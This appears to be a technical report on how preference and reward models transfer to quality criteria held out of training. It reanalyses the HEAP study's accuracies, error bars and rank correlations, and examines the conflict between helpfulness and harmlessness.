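# Transfer between criteria in preference and quality models: why some held-out criteria are learned from others and some are not

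## Preference models, quality criteria and what it means to hold one out

A preference model, or reward model, is a language model that has learned from human comparisons to give text a numerical score. People read two answers to the same question and pick the better one, and training adjusts the model until it tends to score the picked answer higher. Developers then train chatbots to produce text that the model scores highly. Preference models are one type of quality model, which is any model that learns from human judgements to rate text. Other examples include the learned metrics that researchers use to grade machine translation and chatbots fine-tuned to act as judges.

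"Better" always means better by some criterion, such as grammar, helpfulness or offensiveness, and nobody can collect labels in advance for every criterion that might matter. Vu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Objective-Conditioned Active Preference Learning for Multi-Objective Alignment*, point out that the cost of annotation rises linearly with the number of objectives. Some criteria are also hard to label regardless of budget. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, argue that research on making AI safe includes many tasks that lack clear evaluation criteria and on which human judgement is systematically flawed, so a rater's approval doesn't show that the work is right. One of the two remedies they consider is to train on tasks that people can judge and rely on the training to carry over to tasks they can't. Since nobody can check the results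 on those harder tasks directly, researchers have to predict whether the training will carry over.

Holding a criterion out of training and then testing the model on it gives a small version of that problem in which the answers are known. In such experiments, the model sometimes does nearly as well as one trained directly on the criterion, sometimes does no better than chance, and occasionally does much worse than chance.

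### From a pair of answers to a loss

The starting point is a pretrained language model, one that has already learned to predict text. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, add a "value head" to it, a small extra layer that reads the network's internal state at the last token of the text and returns a single number r. Higher means more desirable. For a pair in which raters preferred one text, the loss is

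L = log(1 + exp(r_bad − r_good))

and training lowers the average of L over all pairs.

Suppose the criterion is grammaticality. In a story, Amy queues for a burrito and comes back late from lunch, and the question is why she was late. One answer is "There was a long line at the restaurant", and the other is "Because line long restaurant was". Raters prefer the first. If the model scores the first answer 1.2 and the second 0.4, the loss is log(1 + exp(−0.8)), or about 0.37. If the scores were swapped, the loss would be log(1 + exp(0.8)), or about 1.17, and training would push harder to raise the first score relative to the second. Equal scores give a loss of log 2, or about 0.69. A correct gap of 3 gives a loss of only about 0.05, so pairs that the model already ranks correctly by a wide margin have little further effect on training.

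The formula comes from the Bradley–Terry model of paired comparisons, published in 1952. It assumes that every item has a hidden strength and that the chance of A beating B depends only on the difference:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r_B − r_A))

With a score gap of 0.8, the good answer should win 69% of the time, and the loss is the negative logarithm of that probability. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, compared such predicted probabilities with crowdworkers' choices. Models trained on helpfulness alone were very well calibrated, while those trained on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness were slightly under-confident.

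The loss depends only on the differences between scores. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, proves that adding any constant to all the scores for one prompt leaves every predicted preference unchanged. Amy's two answers could score 101.2 and 100.4, and the model would predict the same preference between them. A raw score therefore doesn't measure whether a text is good in absolute terms, which is why researchers judge these models mainly by how often they put unseen pairs in the right order.

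The design of preference and quality models has barely changed with scale. The central experiment on held-out criteria, in *Automatic Evaluation of Generative Models with Instruction Tuning* (Mehri and Shwartz, 2023), adds a linear layer to BART-base, which has 140 million parameters. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) describes a reward model that uses the same kind of layer and a Bradley–Terry loss on a model with 72 billion parameters, about 500 times as many.

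### Criterion, task and annotation protocol

A criterion is the single respect in which raters compare two outputs. Mehri and Shwartz use "task" to mean a criterion applied to one dataset, so the grammaticality of answers to why-questions and the grammaticality of replies to hate speech are separate tasks.

Two criteria can rank the same pair of answers in opposite orders. In an example from Vu and colleagues, a user asks for the home address of a US senator. One answer supplies a purported address and the other declines. The answer with the address scores 9.63 on helpfulness and −30.25 on harmlessness, while the refusal scores −0.46 and 15.13. These scores come from two existing reward models, not from human raters. If the helpfulness scores are used as r in the pairwise loss, the loss is practically zero when the label records the more helpful answer and about 10 when it records the more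 harmless one. A model that gives each text a single number can't rank this pair correctly under both criteria unless it also receives the criterion as input, as some models do.

At least two criteria disagreed on 29% to 80% of the pairs that the selection method of Vu and colleagues chose for labelling, depending on the dataset and the training round. That is probably well above the rate in ordinary data, because the method tends to select conflicting pairs. Some of the conflicts are also trivial, such as when both responses are refusals that differ only in phrasing.

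A label's meaning depends on the annotation protocol as well as the criterion's name. The protocol includes who did the labelling, what instructions and scale they used, and how the researchers turned the ratings into pairs. Under the guidelines for *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a dataset of human preferences, raters could call one response slightly better, better or much better than the other, or declare that neither was valid, and were asked to write a justification of 10 to 50 words. Other datasets record only which response was preferred.

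*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) gives two examples of preference labels that differ from absolute judgments of safety. In PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of safety comparisons, the "chosen" answer is the safer of two but may still be unsafe, and an automatic filter judged 82.2% of the chosen answers unsafe. In HH-RLHF, a set of dialogue comparisons, the filter judged 87.2% of the rejected answers safe. One of these was a refusal to give out a senator's home address, rejected because it was less helpful than the other answer.

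### Three tests that look alike

Researchers use "generalisation" to describe how a model performs on anything it was not trained on, so the word covers at least three different tests of a quality model.

- **New examples.** The researcher sets aside some of the labelled pairs at random, trains on the rest and tests on the ones set aside. Criterion, dataset and protocol all stay the same.
- **New dataset.** The model trains on helpfulness in one collection of dialogues and faces helpfulness in another.
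- **New criterion.** The model trains on, say, grammaticality and informativeness, and faces offensiveness.

*State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022), a review of the field, offers a more formal way to distinguish new examples, new datasets and new criteria. Let p(x) be the distribution of texts and p(y|x) the distribution of labels given a text. New examples change neither distribution. A new dataset changes p(x) but, ideally, not p(y|x). A new criterion changes p(y|x). For example, a sentence that counts as negative when the task is sentiment can count as positive when the task is toxicity. The review also notes that if the same text has contradictory labels in training and testing, it is unclear what a model should do with it. Success on a new criterion therefore needs some explanation. Perhaps the old and new labels happen to agree, or perhaps something in the input indicated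 that the criterion had changed.

The rest of this report focuses on the new-criterion test and uses the new-dataset test as a control. If accuracy drops when only the dataset changes, a similar drop on a new criterion may have little to do with the criterion.

Comparing datasets within the same broad category, helpfulness or harmlessness, is only a rough control. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) made such comparisons and found that prompts, response styles and labelling policies all changed together, so a loss of accuracy could not be attributed to any one of them. Keeping the texts fixed and changing only the criterion gives a cleaner comparison. *BeaverTails* (2023) makes this possible because it provides separate helpfulness and harmlessness rankings of the same responses.

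### Four ways to train

Mehri and Shwartz gathered human judgements for 22 tasks into one collection, HEAP, and trained models on it in four ways. If the target task is judging the grammaticality of answers to why-questions, single-task training uses only the training pairs for that task. Multi-task training uses the training pairs for all 22 tasks, including the target. Cross-task training uses the pairs for every task except the target. Cross-cluster training uses only the pairs for a handpicked group of tasks that resemble the target, and also excludes the target itself. The test pairs are the same in all four cases.

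The most important comparison for transfer is between cross-task and single-task training. Single-task accuracy shows whether a model of this kind can learn the criterion from the available labels. Cross-task accuracy shows how much of the criterion it learns from other criteria. Multi-task accuracy shows whether other tasks help once the target's own labels are included in training, so a high figure is not evidence of transfer to an unseen criterion.

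Cross-task training holds out a task, but the model sometimes still trains on the same criterion in another task. HEAP includes grammaticality twice, once for answers to why-questions and once for replies to hate speech. A model that never trains on the first still trains on the second, so testing it on the first is closer to testing a familiar criterion on a new dataset. A strict test of a held-out criterion requires removing that criterion's labels from all the training data.

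### Reading the scores

Pair accuracy is the share of test pairs in which the model gives the preferred output the higher score. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) gives a formula that counts one for each pair where the accepted answer outscores the rejected one and zero otherwise, then takes the average. The size of the gap between the two scores doesn't affect the result, and random guessing gives 50%.

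The top of the accuracy scale is harder to set because raters disagree. In *TASTE* (2026), a dataset in which panels of five designers compared AI-generated graphics, a single designer matches the panel's verdict only about 74% of the time, so a model that reached 74% would do as well as a typical rater. Accuracy also depends on how difficult the pairs are. Bai and colleagues found that it fell when they kept only pairs in which both answers scored highly. So 65% on one criterion and 75% on another may reflect equally good learning, and it is safer to compare two models on the same test pairs.

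Some studies also report Spearman's rank correlation, which compares how the model's scores and the original human ratings order the whole test set. It is 1 when the orderings match, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. It needs graded ratings, which Mehri and Shwartz had for 11 of their 22 tasks. The two measures can disagree, because a model trained on pairs that share a prompt can order every such pair correctly and still order answers to different prompts badly. Adding a constant to all the scores for one prompt doesn't change the pairwise loss.

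Collapse means pair accuracy near or below 50% on a held-out criterion that the same kind of model can learn when it trains on that criterion. On one HEAP task, which asks how reasonable a rewritten story ending is, a cross-task result of 48.1% does not count as collapse, because direct training reached only 51.8%.

Reversal is the more extreme failure, in which accuracy falls so far below 50% that the model systematically ranks pairs the wrong way round. With cross-task training, Mehri and Shwartz recorded 49.55% on the offensiveness of hate speech, which is close to chance, and 28.50% on the offensiveness of replies to it, which is a reversal.

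Chance can't easily explain the lower figure, even though the test set was small. HEAP has 685 pairs for that task, and about a tenth of them, roughly 68, were for testing. Guessing would get 34 right on average, with a standard deviation of about 4. The model averaged between 19 and 20 right over five training runs, about three and a half standard deviations lower. Small dips below 50% are weak evidence with 68 pairs, since a score of 45% is well within what guessing produces.

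At 50% accuracy, the model's ranking carries no usable information about the criterion on average. Its scores may be unrelated to offensiveness, or they may follow some feature that points the right way in half the pairs and the wrong way in the other half. A chatbot trained against such scores would receive noise on that criterion. At 28%, the scores do carry information, but in the wrong direction, so training against them would push the chatbot towards the outputs that raters had put second. Reversing every ranking would give 71.5% accuracy, which is more than the 67.35% that direct training achieved on the same task. But finding out that the rankings need reversing takes some labels for the held-out criterion, and there may not be any.

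## The HEAP study of 22 criteria: which held-out criteria transferred and which did not

Mehri and Shwartz built HEAP (Human Evaluations of Answer Pairs), the source of the 28.50% figure, from eight datasets of human judgments that other researchers had collected. The judged texts include advice on personal problems, answers to why-questions about short stories, next sentences for a described scene, sentences built around a list of given words, rewritten story endings, and sentences that strengthen or weaken a conclusion. Two datasets contain counter-narratives, which are replies that argue against a hateful post. HEAP has 229,104 pairs spread very unevenly across 22 criteria. The next-sentence dataset, HellaSwag, accounts for 65% of the pairs, while several criteria have fewer than 800.

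The original researchers collected their ratings in different ways. In *TellMeWhy*, Lal, Mooney and colleagues (2021) had crowdworkers rate answers to why-questions on five-point scales for grammaticality and validity (whether the answer gives a plausible reason that fits the story). In *Using Pre-Trained Language Models for Producing Counter Narratives Against Hate Speech*, Tekiroğlu, Bonaldi and colleagues (2022) trained two annotators to rate five machine-written replies to each of 200 hateful posts for suitability, specificity and grammaticality. The annotators also marked each reply they would be willing to edit and use ("choose-or-not") and picked the best of the five. In *Towards Automatic Generation of Messages Countering Online Hate Speech and Microaggressions*, Ashida and Komachi (2022) had three crowdworkers score each reply from 0 to 4 on informativeness, stance and offensiveness.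 Mehri and Shwartz converted all of these judgments into pairs in which one response is better than the other.

BART-base takes as input an instruction, such as one to determine how informative the counter-narrative is, followed by the context and the text to score. Mehri and Shwartz expected transfer because a model that had learned to follow 21 instructions might be able to follow a 22nd. They wrote several versions of each instruction and kept the one that did best on that task's validation pairs, so a few labels for the held-out criterion influenced the experiment. The learning rate was 0.00002 for 19 of the 22 held-out tasks and 15 times higher for the other three, two of which were the offensiveness criteria.

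### The averages and the spread

Averaged over the 22 criteria, single-task training reached 63.24%, multi-task training 68.82%, and cross-task training, in which the model never trained on the target task, 54.85%. Mehri and Shwartz report an average of 50.58% for BART without any training on HEAP. The individual figures in their table average 48.28%, but both numbers are close to the 50% expected from guessing. Single-task training therefore gained about 13 points over guessing, and cross-task training gained about 5, a little over a third as much.

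Hardly any single criterion looks like the average. Eight of them show the range:

| Criterion | Pairs in HEAP | Single-task (%) | Multi-task (%) | Cross-task (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informativeness of a counter-narrative | 783 | 83.59 | 76.92 | 70.88 |
| Choose-or-not | 884 | 64.54 | 68.18 | 68.16 |
| Best counter-narrative | 1,000 | 50.60 | 79.32 | 63.00 |
| Grammaticality of a counter-narrative | 863 | 77.67 | 82.17 | 62.84 |
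| Plausibility of a sentence built from given words | 1,079 | 77.96 | 79.32 | 54.32 |
| Stance of a counter-narrative | 724 | 76.39 | 71.30 | 51.60 |
| Question answerability | 1,917 | 58.96 | 75.17 | 42.19 |
| Offensiveness of a counter-narrative | 685 | 67.35 | 69.12 | 28.50 |

The clearest comparison is between informativeness and stance. *CHASM*, the corpus released by Ashida and Komachi (2022), includes scores for informativeness, stance and offensiveness with every reply, so these criteria share their texts and rating procedure. BART could learn both informativeness and stance when it trained on them directly. When Mehri and Shwartz held out informativeness, BART kept about 60% of its advantage over guessing on that criterion, but it kept only about 6% when they held out stance. The texts and the way Ashida and Komachi recruited raters can't explain that difference.

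Choose-or-not did as well held out as it did with direct training, but this is weak evidence of transfer because the model still trained on "best" and "suitability" labels that the same two annotators had given to the same replies. A reply that an annotator calls the best of five is very likely one the annotator would also use. Test pairs may also have leaked into training, since HEAP splits each task's pairs at random, and Mehri and Shwartz describe no step that keeps the same two replies from appearing in both the choose-or-not test pairs and the "best" training pairs.

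Question answerability is also the only one of the 22 criteria used to rate questions. It measures whether a question makes sense and whether the story contains the answer. It isn't obvious what the model could have learned about it from the other 21 criteria.

Mehri and Shwartz noted that cross-task training did much worse than no training (55.07%) on the offensiveness of counter-narratives, and said they had no reasonable explanation. The direction of Ashida and Komachi's scales may be relevant, because 4 is the best score for informativeness and stance but the worst for offensiveness.

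### How much of this is noise?

The untrained model's accuracy ranged from 37.50% on one of the story-ending criteria to 58.97% on the grammaticality of answers, which gives a rough idea of how much results vary without any transfer. Its results across the 22 criteria have a standard deviation of 5.3 points, compared with 9.5 for the cross-task results. So transfer does vary between criteria, but a good part of the spread would exist even without that variation.

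Only eight of the 22 cross-task results fall outside the untrained model's range. Offensiveness of counter-narratives is below the range, and seven criteria are above it: informativeness, choose-or-not, suitability, "best", the grammaticality of counter-narratives, and the two criteria for sentences that weaken or strengthen a conclusion. For all seven, the training data still included at least one other criterion from the same dataset. That alone isn't enough for transfer, since the same was true of stance and question answerability, whose results stayed within the range.

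A more exact check uses the size of the test sets. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the usual formula for the standard error of an accuracy p measured on n independent items:

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

The offensiveness of counter-narratives has only about 68 test pairs, so the standard error at p = 0.5 is 6.1 points, and a model that guesses will usually score between about 38% and 62%. By the same calculation, the scores for plausibility (54.32%) and stance (51.60%) can't be distinguished from guessing. Informativeness and choose-or-not are each more than three standard errors above 50%, while "best" and grammaticality are between two and three above.

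At 42.19%, question answerability is about 2.2 standard errors below 50%. That would be suggestive if the experiment had only one criterion, but with 22, guessing should produce a result that far from 50% about once. It is better to treat this result as a failure to transfer than as evidence that the model ranked questions backwards.

Luck is still unlikely to explain the 28.50%, because even with 22 criteria it would produce a result that far below 50% only once or twice in a hundred such studies. The simple formula gives intervals that are slightly too narrow for small tests. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated many evaluations with known true accuracies and found that, with 100 items, intervals meant to contain the true value 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time. They recommend the Wilson interval instead. For 28.50% on 68 pairs,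 it runs from about 19% to 40%, still well below 50%.

The ± figure that Mehri and Shwartz print next to each accuracy measures how much the five training runs differed and doesn't include the error from having so few test pairs. For offensiveness it is 3.64, so one bad run didn't cause the reversal. For single-task training on question answerability it is 14.58, so the outcome depended heavily on the random seed. Averaging over five runs removes some noise. Miller works through a similar case, in which a model answers each question several times and the questions range evenly from very hard to very easy. Under those assumptions, five repeats would cut a standard error of 6.1 points to about 4. More repeats would help little, because all the runs are tested on the same 68 pairs.

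The formula also assumes that the pairs are independent, and they plainly aren't for the offensiveness of hate speech. HEAP has 29,970 pairs for this criterion, each comparing two posts. But Ashida and Komachi collected ratings for only 1,020 combinations of a post and a reply, with three replies to a post, which implies about 340 posts. Each post would then appear in around 176 pairs. Treating the 2,997 test pairs as independent gives a standard error of 0.9 points, so the true error must be larger. Miller found that allowing for this sort of dependence tripled the standard error on one reading-comprehension test. Because the posts recur so often, nearly every post in the test pairs had already appeared in the training pairs under single-task training. The 68.81% that Mehri and Shwartz report for that training therefore probably overstates how well the model would judge new posts.

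Comparisons between two ways of training are less certain still, because both accuracies carry an error. Mehri and Shwartz list five tasks on which cross-task training beat single-task training, including three on counter-narratives, which are choose-or-not (by 4 points), suitability (by 6) and "best" (by 12). If we treat the two errors as independent, none of these three gaps reaches two standard errors, while the 25-point drop for stance is more than three. Miller recommends comparing two models pair by pair, which usually gives a smaller error but requires the individual results, not just the averages.

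### A good accuracy with no rank correlation

In the cross-task experiment, informativeness has the best accuracy of any criterion, with 71% of pairs ranked correctly, but one of the worst rank correlations. Mehri and Shwartz report almost no correlation between the cross-task model's scores and the human ratings (Spearman −0.014), compared with 0.574 for the model trained directly on informativeness.

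A model can have high pair accuracy and still have a low correlation with human ratings. Suppose two posts have two replies each. Raters give the replies to the first post 3 and 1, and the replies to the second post 4 and 2. The model scores them 5 and 4, then 1 and 0. Its pair accuracy is 100% because it orders the replies to each post correctly. But it ranks both replies to the first post above both replies to the second, and its Spearman correlation with the human ratings across all four replies is zero.

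The pairwise loss does not correct such mismatches between prompts. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, studied how they affect the use of reward models to filter a dataset. They trained otherwise matched models with and without a term that ties each prompt's average score to its average human rating. In the larger of their two model sizes, the version without the term had slightly higher pair accuracy, 76.1% against 75.3%. But when each model selected the top 30% of responses from the whole pool, the version without the term selected responses that were worse by 0.118 points on a scale from 0 to 4. That disagreement is far smaller than the one in HEAP, so the result shows that the mechanism exists but not that it explains the whole gap.

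Mehri and Shwartz don't state how they grouped the ratings to compute the correlation, and the grouping matters here. In *Analyzing and Evaluating Correlation Measures in NLG Meta-Evaluation*, Gao, Hu and colleagues (2024) distinguish four ways to do it. One pools every output in the dataset and computes a single correlation. Another computes a correlation for each input separately and averages them. They found that the choice changes which evaluation metrics rank highest, and that some studies don't say which grouping they used. If a model orders 71% of the pairs within each post correctly and 29% wrongly, the correlation within posts should be clearly positive, around 0.4. A value of −0.014 makes much more sense if Mehri and Shwartz pooled all the posts.

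If so, the cross-task model would help somewhat in choosing the most informative of three replies to one post, but not in finding the most informative replies in a large collection. The pair results are strong evidence that the model ranked the offensiveness of counter-narratives backwards, but the pooled scores are not. Their rank correlation was −0.125, which chance could easily produce because the 68 test pairs contain at most 136 texts. The best rank correlation in the cross-task experiment was 0.268, for sentences that weaken a conclusion, where pair accuracy was a more modest 62.03%.

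### Training only on similar criteria

Mehri and Shwartz suspected that training on too many unrelated tasks caused the problem. To test this, they ran cross-cluster training on three groups of criteria. Criteria in the first group, such as the quality of advice or the plausibility of an explanation, require a deep understanding of the context. Those in the second, which include grammaticality, specificity and offensiveness, require little or none. The third group contains the hate-speech criteria.

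Accuracy fell in the first group and rose in the other two. They concluded that a group of closely related tasks helps and a diverse one doesn't. The averages lean heavily on two criteria, however, as a recalculation from their individual results shows:

| Group | Trained on all other tasks (%) | Trained on the group only (%) | Change (points) | Change without offensiveness of counter-narratives | Change without offensiveness or stance of counter-narratives |
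|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context needed (9 criteria) | 55.26 | 50.03 | −5.2 | not in group | not in group |
| Little or no context needed (10) | 52.96 | 55.67 | +2.7 | +1.3 | −0.3 |
| Hate speech (9) | 56.41 | 60.30 | +3.9 | +2.3 | +0.3 |

Accuracy on the offensiveness of counter-narratives rose from 28.50% to 43.96% in one group and 45.38% in the other. These gains raise the average considerably, but with 68 test pairs, both of the higher figures are compatible with guessing. The narrower training removed a backwards ranking without producing a usable one. Stance is a much better example of what Mehri and Shwartz had in mind, since its accuracy rose from 51.60% to 65.75% and 67.58%. Apart from these two criteria, training on a group made almost no difference on average.

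Among the remaining criteria, informativeness, which had transferred best, fell by 16 points in the group that needs little context and by 14 in the hate-speech group. The model must have learned to judge it largely from tasks about other things, such as advice or stories. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that a held-out criterion needs similar tasks. In the hate-speech group, specificity rose by 11 points and "best" by 6, while choose-or-not fell by 4 and suitability didn't change. Most of these changes are within the noise.

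The fall in the first group is easier to trust because seven of its nine criteria went down. The largest drop, from 62.03% to 43.86%, was for sentences that weaken a conclusion. HellaSwag makes up 86% of the pairs in that group, but its large share does not seem to explain the fall, since the average dropped by another point when Mehri and Shwartz left it out. Training also took much less time without it, which suggests that most of those 149,841 pairs had little effect, good or bad, on the other criteria.

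The HEAP study also tested the narrowest grouping, training only on criteria from a single dataset, and reported that accuracy rose in all three cases: from 48.66% to 53.06% for why-questions, from 60.56% to 61.94% for sentences that strengthen or weaken a conclusion, and from 50.91% to 53.22% for rewritten stories. The first two pairs of figures appear to be reversed. In the main table of cross-task accuracies, the three why-question criteria have accuracies of 58.12%, 58.87% and 42.19%, which average 53.06%, and the two criteria on strengthening and weakening average 61.94%. The text gives both averages as the results of training on a single dataset. Only the figures for rewritten stories are in the order the main table implies. On this reading, training on a single dataset lowered accuracy in two of the three cases.

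Strengthening and weakening each have only one sibling, so in the narrow experiment the model trained on one and was tested on the other. It averaged 60.56%, barely below the 61.94% it reached when trained on all 21 other tasks, so nearly all of the transfer could have come from the sibling. But both criteria also belong to the first group, where the model trained on the sibling and seven other tasks, and there they averaged about 47%. Adding seven less relevant tasks to the sibling lowered the average, and adding all the remaining tasks raised it again. Mehri and Shwartz don't discuss this pattern, and no simple rule about similarity predicts it.

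### Dataset size, ease and subjectivity

Mehri and Shwartz examined whether transfer depends on how many examples a task has and found a correlation of only 0.16. (Subtracting the single-task accuracies from the cross-task ones in their table gives −0.16, so they may have counted a loss as positive. The relationship is weak in either direction.) They concluded that the number of examples per task is not the most important factor, but the correlation provides little support for that conclusion. It is based on the number of pairs for the held-out task. Cross-task training doesn't use those pairs, so they can affect only the single-task baseline. HellaSwag is also so much larger than the other tasks that the calculation mostly compares it with the other 21. Testing whether the amount of data matters for transfer would require varying how much the model sees of the related tasks.

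Their second suggestion is that some criteria are easier. Models judge grammaticality well, for instance, without help from other tasks. This explains some of the single-task results, but models don't necessarily learn an easy criterion from other criteria. Over the 22 criteria, the correlation between single-task and cross-task accuracy is about 0.15, or 0.26 if the offensiveness of counter-narratives is excluded. Stance and the plausibility of sentences built from given words were among the four easiest criteria to learn directly, but the test detected no transfer to either. Accuracy on "best" was at chance after training on its own labels, but reached 63% after training only on other criteria.

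They also suggest that some criteria may be more subjective, so that raters disagree and the labels are worse. Agreement figures from the original datasets allow a partial check. Ashida and Komachi report Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. For replies to hate speech by GPT-3, the strongest of the three systems they tested, alpha was 0.76 for stance, 0.72 for offensiveness and 0.53 for informativeness. For the two weaker systems, it was between 0.28 and 0.38 on all three criteria. Raters therefore agreed no more about informativeness than about the other two criteria, and clearly less for GPT-3. Yet informativeness was the criterion in HEAP that BART learned best, and also the one that transferred best.

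The validity of answers to why-questions is another criterion where subjectivity probably doesn't explain the low accuracy. Single-task training reached only 44.35%, although Lal and colleagues measured high agreement, 0.81 on a comparable scale. This is weaker evidence, because they measured agreement on answers written by people, about 95% of which were valid, while HEAP consists of judgements of machine-written text. A shortage of data is a more likely cause. The task has 598 pairs, about 480 of them for training, and accuracy rose to 65.22% when the model also trained on the other tasks.

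## The view that transfer follows agreement between criteria

The simplest explanation for HEAP's uneven results is that transfer depends only on how far the criteria's labels agree. A model trained on criterion A should do well on criterion B to the extent that A and B rank the same pairs the same way. If A and B are unrelated, the model should do no better than guessing, and if they conflict, it should rank pairs backwards. On this view, the model that scored 28.50% on the offensiveness of counter-narratives had learned its training criteria well, but those criteria tend to favour the more offensive replies.

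This view is appealing because it explains success, collapse and reversal with one quantity, the overlap between two criteria. It doesn't require the model to understand the held-out criterion, or even to detect that the criterion has changed.

### From a correlation to an accuracy

The view can be made exact with one assumption. Take a pair of outputs, and let X be the difference between their scores on criterion A and Y the difference on criterion B. Suppose that X and Y follow a joint normal distribution with mean zero and correlation ρ, and scale both to have variance 1. Then

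Y = ρX + √(1 − ρ²) Z

where Z is normal and independent of X. If we plot each pair as a point (X, Z), the cloud of points is perfectly round, so every direction from the centre is equally likely. Criterion A prefers the first output on one side of the line X = 0, and criterion B prefers it on one side of the line Y = 0. The two criteria disagree only in the two opposite wedges between these lines. Each wedge has an angle of arccos(ρ), so together they contain a share arccos(ρ)/π of all the pairs. A model that ranks every pair correctly by A therefore has this accuracy on B:

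accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π

A correlation of 0.5 gives 66.7%, a correlation of 0 gives 50%, and a correlation of −0.625 gives 28.5%, the figure for offensiveness in HEAP. Even at a correlation of 0.5, a perfect judge of one criterion gets a third of the pairs wrong on the other.

For a model that judges A perfectly, the view is true by definition, because the model's accuracy on B is the share of pairs on which A and B agree. The arcsine only converts a correlation into that share. For imperfect, trained models, the view is an empirical claim that they learn mostly A from labels for A, rather than something else that happened to accompany A in the training data.

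Using the rule to convert an accuracy back to a correlation needs care for the same reason. The result is the correlation between B and the model's scores, which include the model's errors. If the scores correlate with A at α, and their errors are unrelated to B, they correlate with B at only αρ. For example, a model that has learned A to 75% accuracy has an α of 0.71. If the true correlation ρ between A and B is 0.5, the model's scores correlate with B at 0.35, and its accuracy on B is 61.5% instead of 66.7%. Noise in the labels for B also pulls the accuracy towards 50%.

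So if the view is right about offensiveness, the true correlation between the criteria should be even more negative than −0.625. That is a strong correlation to expect, since by the same conversion, the 67.35% from direct training corresponds to a correlation of only 0.52 between the model's scores and the offensiveness labels. But the test was small, and its interval of 19% to 40% translates into correlations from −0.83 to −0.31, so a moderate conflict between the criteria would also fit. The scores in CHASM would make it easy to check how offensiveness correlates with informativeness and stance.

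### Helpfulness and harmlessness

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports the best-known case of reversal. Bai and colleagues trained preference models on 42,000 comparisons each, varying the mixture from all helpfulness to all harmlessness in steps of 10%. Models trained on only one criterion scored far below chance on the other.

The request for a senator's home address shows how this could happen. A model that has learned to reward refusals will rank many helpfulness pairs backwards, and one that has learned to reward full answers will rank many harmlessness pairs backwards.

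Mixing the data largely removed the problem. In the larger models, average accuracy across the two criteria rose steeply once the mixture contained some of each, then stayed fairly flat. Smaller models improved more gradually and depended more on the right balance. The same pattern appeared when Bai and colleagues kept the data fixed and gave harmlessness ten times its usual weight in the loss. Accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% in the model with 13 million parameters and by only 1.5% in the one with 52 billion. They suggest that the mixed models may first identify the kind of conversation they are scoring and then apply the matching criterion. If so, a single score can serve both criteria because the model can infer from the text which one to use. They also mixed in comparisons of summaries without reducing accuracy on either kind of data, and concluded that the conflict between helpfulness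 and harmlessness is fairly unusual.

However, the experiment is weak evidence for the agreement view. Crowdworkers picked the more helpful reply in one set of conversations and the more harmful reply in another, so no pair has both labels. Bai and colleagues infer from the poor accuracy that the criteria are anti-correlated, so using the anti-correlation to explain the accuracy would be circular. Any transfer result could be "explained" this way once it is known.

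The defender's best reply to the charge of circularity is that overlap can be measured in advance. *BeaverTails* has about 362,000 pairs labelled on both criteria, and *PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024) also had annotators label the same pairs twice. With data like this, a researcher can count how often the two labels agree, write down the predicted accuracy and only then train the model. This answers the charge in principle, but the 2022 result didn't come from such a test.

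The well-known reversal also doesn't always appear. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) used the HH-RLHF data that Bai and colleagues had collected, and found that a model trained only on harmlessness ranked 49.5% of helpfulness pairs correctly, which is about chance rather than below it. Training on helpfulness gave 72.6%, and training on both gave 68.2%. The study also tested the models on jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to trick a chatbot into a harmful answer. The helpfulness model preferred the harmful answer for 52.4% of these prompts, again close to chance, while the harmlessness model did so for 3.7%. The helpfulness test covered only harmless requests, and the models differed from those in the 2022 experiment. Either difference could explain why the reversal did not appear.

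*Distributional Preference Learning* offers some evidence of conflict that doesn't depend on a transfer test. Its models give each reply a range of scores instead of a single score, which lets us estimate how much of the variation in preferences the text explains. In one version of the method, the share was 0.89 for the helpfulness data, 0.77 for the harmlessness data and 0.53 for the two combined. In the other version, it was 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. In both versions, the text explains less of the variation when the data are combined, as we would expect if the criteria conflict.

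### The same two criteria can agree on some pairs and conflict on others

Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, trained 54 small reward models on HH-RLHF, a third of them on helpfulness, a third on harmlessness and a third on both. They then tested them on existing benchmarks, including two sources of pairs in which one answer is better than the other. AlpacaEval contains ordinary requests. Most of LLMBar is adversarial: the worse answer looks helpful on the surface but doesn't do what the user asked. The table gives their average accuracies:

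| Test pairs | Trained on helpfulness (%) | Trained on harmlessness (%) | Trained on both (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval, easy | 87.4 | 17.8 | 88.4 |
| AlpacaEval, hard | 95.6 | 15.9 | 94.2 |
| LLMBar, natural | 61.4 | 44.4 | 57.2 |
| LLMBar, adversarial (manual) | 20.7 | 65.5 | 20.9 |
| LLMBar, adversarial (neighbour) | 23.5 | 74.3 | 21.4 |

The harmlessness models usually preferred the worse answer on ordinary requests and the better answer on adversarial ones, while the helpfulness models did the opposite. Under the arcsine rule, the harmlessness models' scores correlate with answer quality at about −0.85 on the easy AlpacaEval pairs and +0.69 on the "neighbour" pairs, so no single correlation between harmlessness and quality could have predicted both results.

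On the adversarial pairs, the models trained on both criteria did about as badly as the helpfulness models. Of the helpfulness test items that at least one single-criterion model got right, the models trained on both got only 57% right on average. Tanwar and Atanasova used small versions of GPT-2 and SmolLM2, so this fits the earlier finding that small models do worse with mixtures.

They also switched off the 10% of neurons most active on harmlessness data. The harmlessness models' accuracy then rose from 17.8% to 35.4% on the easy AlpacaEval pairs and fell from 74.3% to 62.3% on the "neighbour" pairs. Both figures moved towards 50%, as we'd expect if a single learned preference had caused both the below-chance accuracy on the easy pairs and the high accuracy on the neighbour pairs. This evidence is only suggestive, because damaging a network tends to push any accuracy towards chance.

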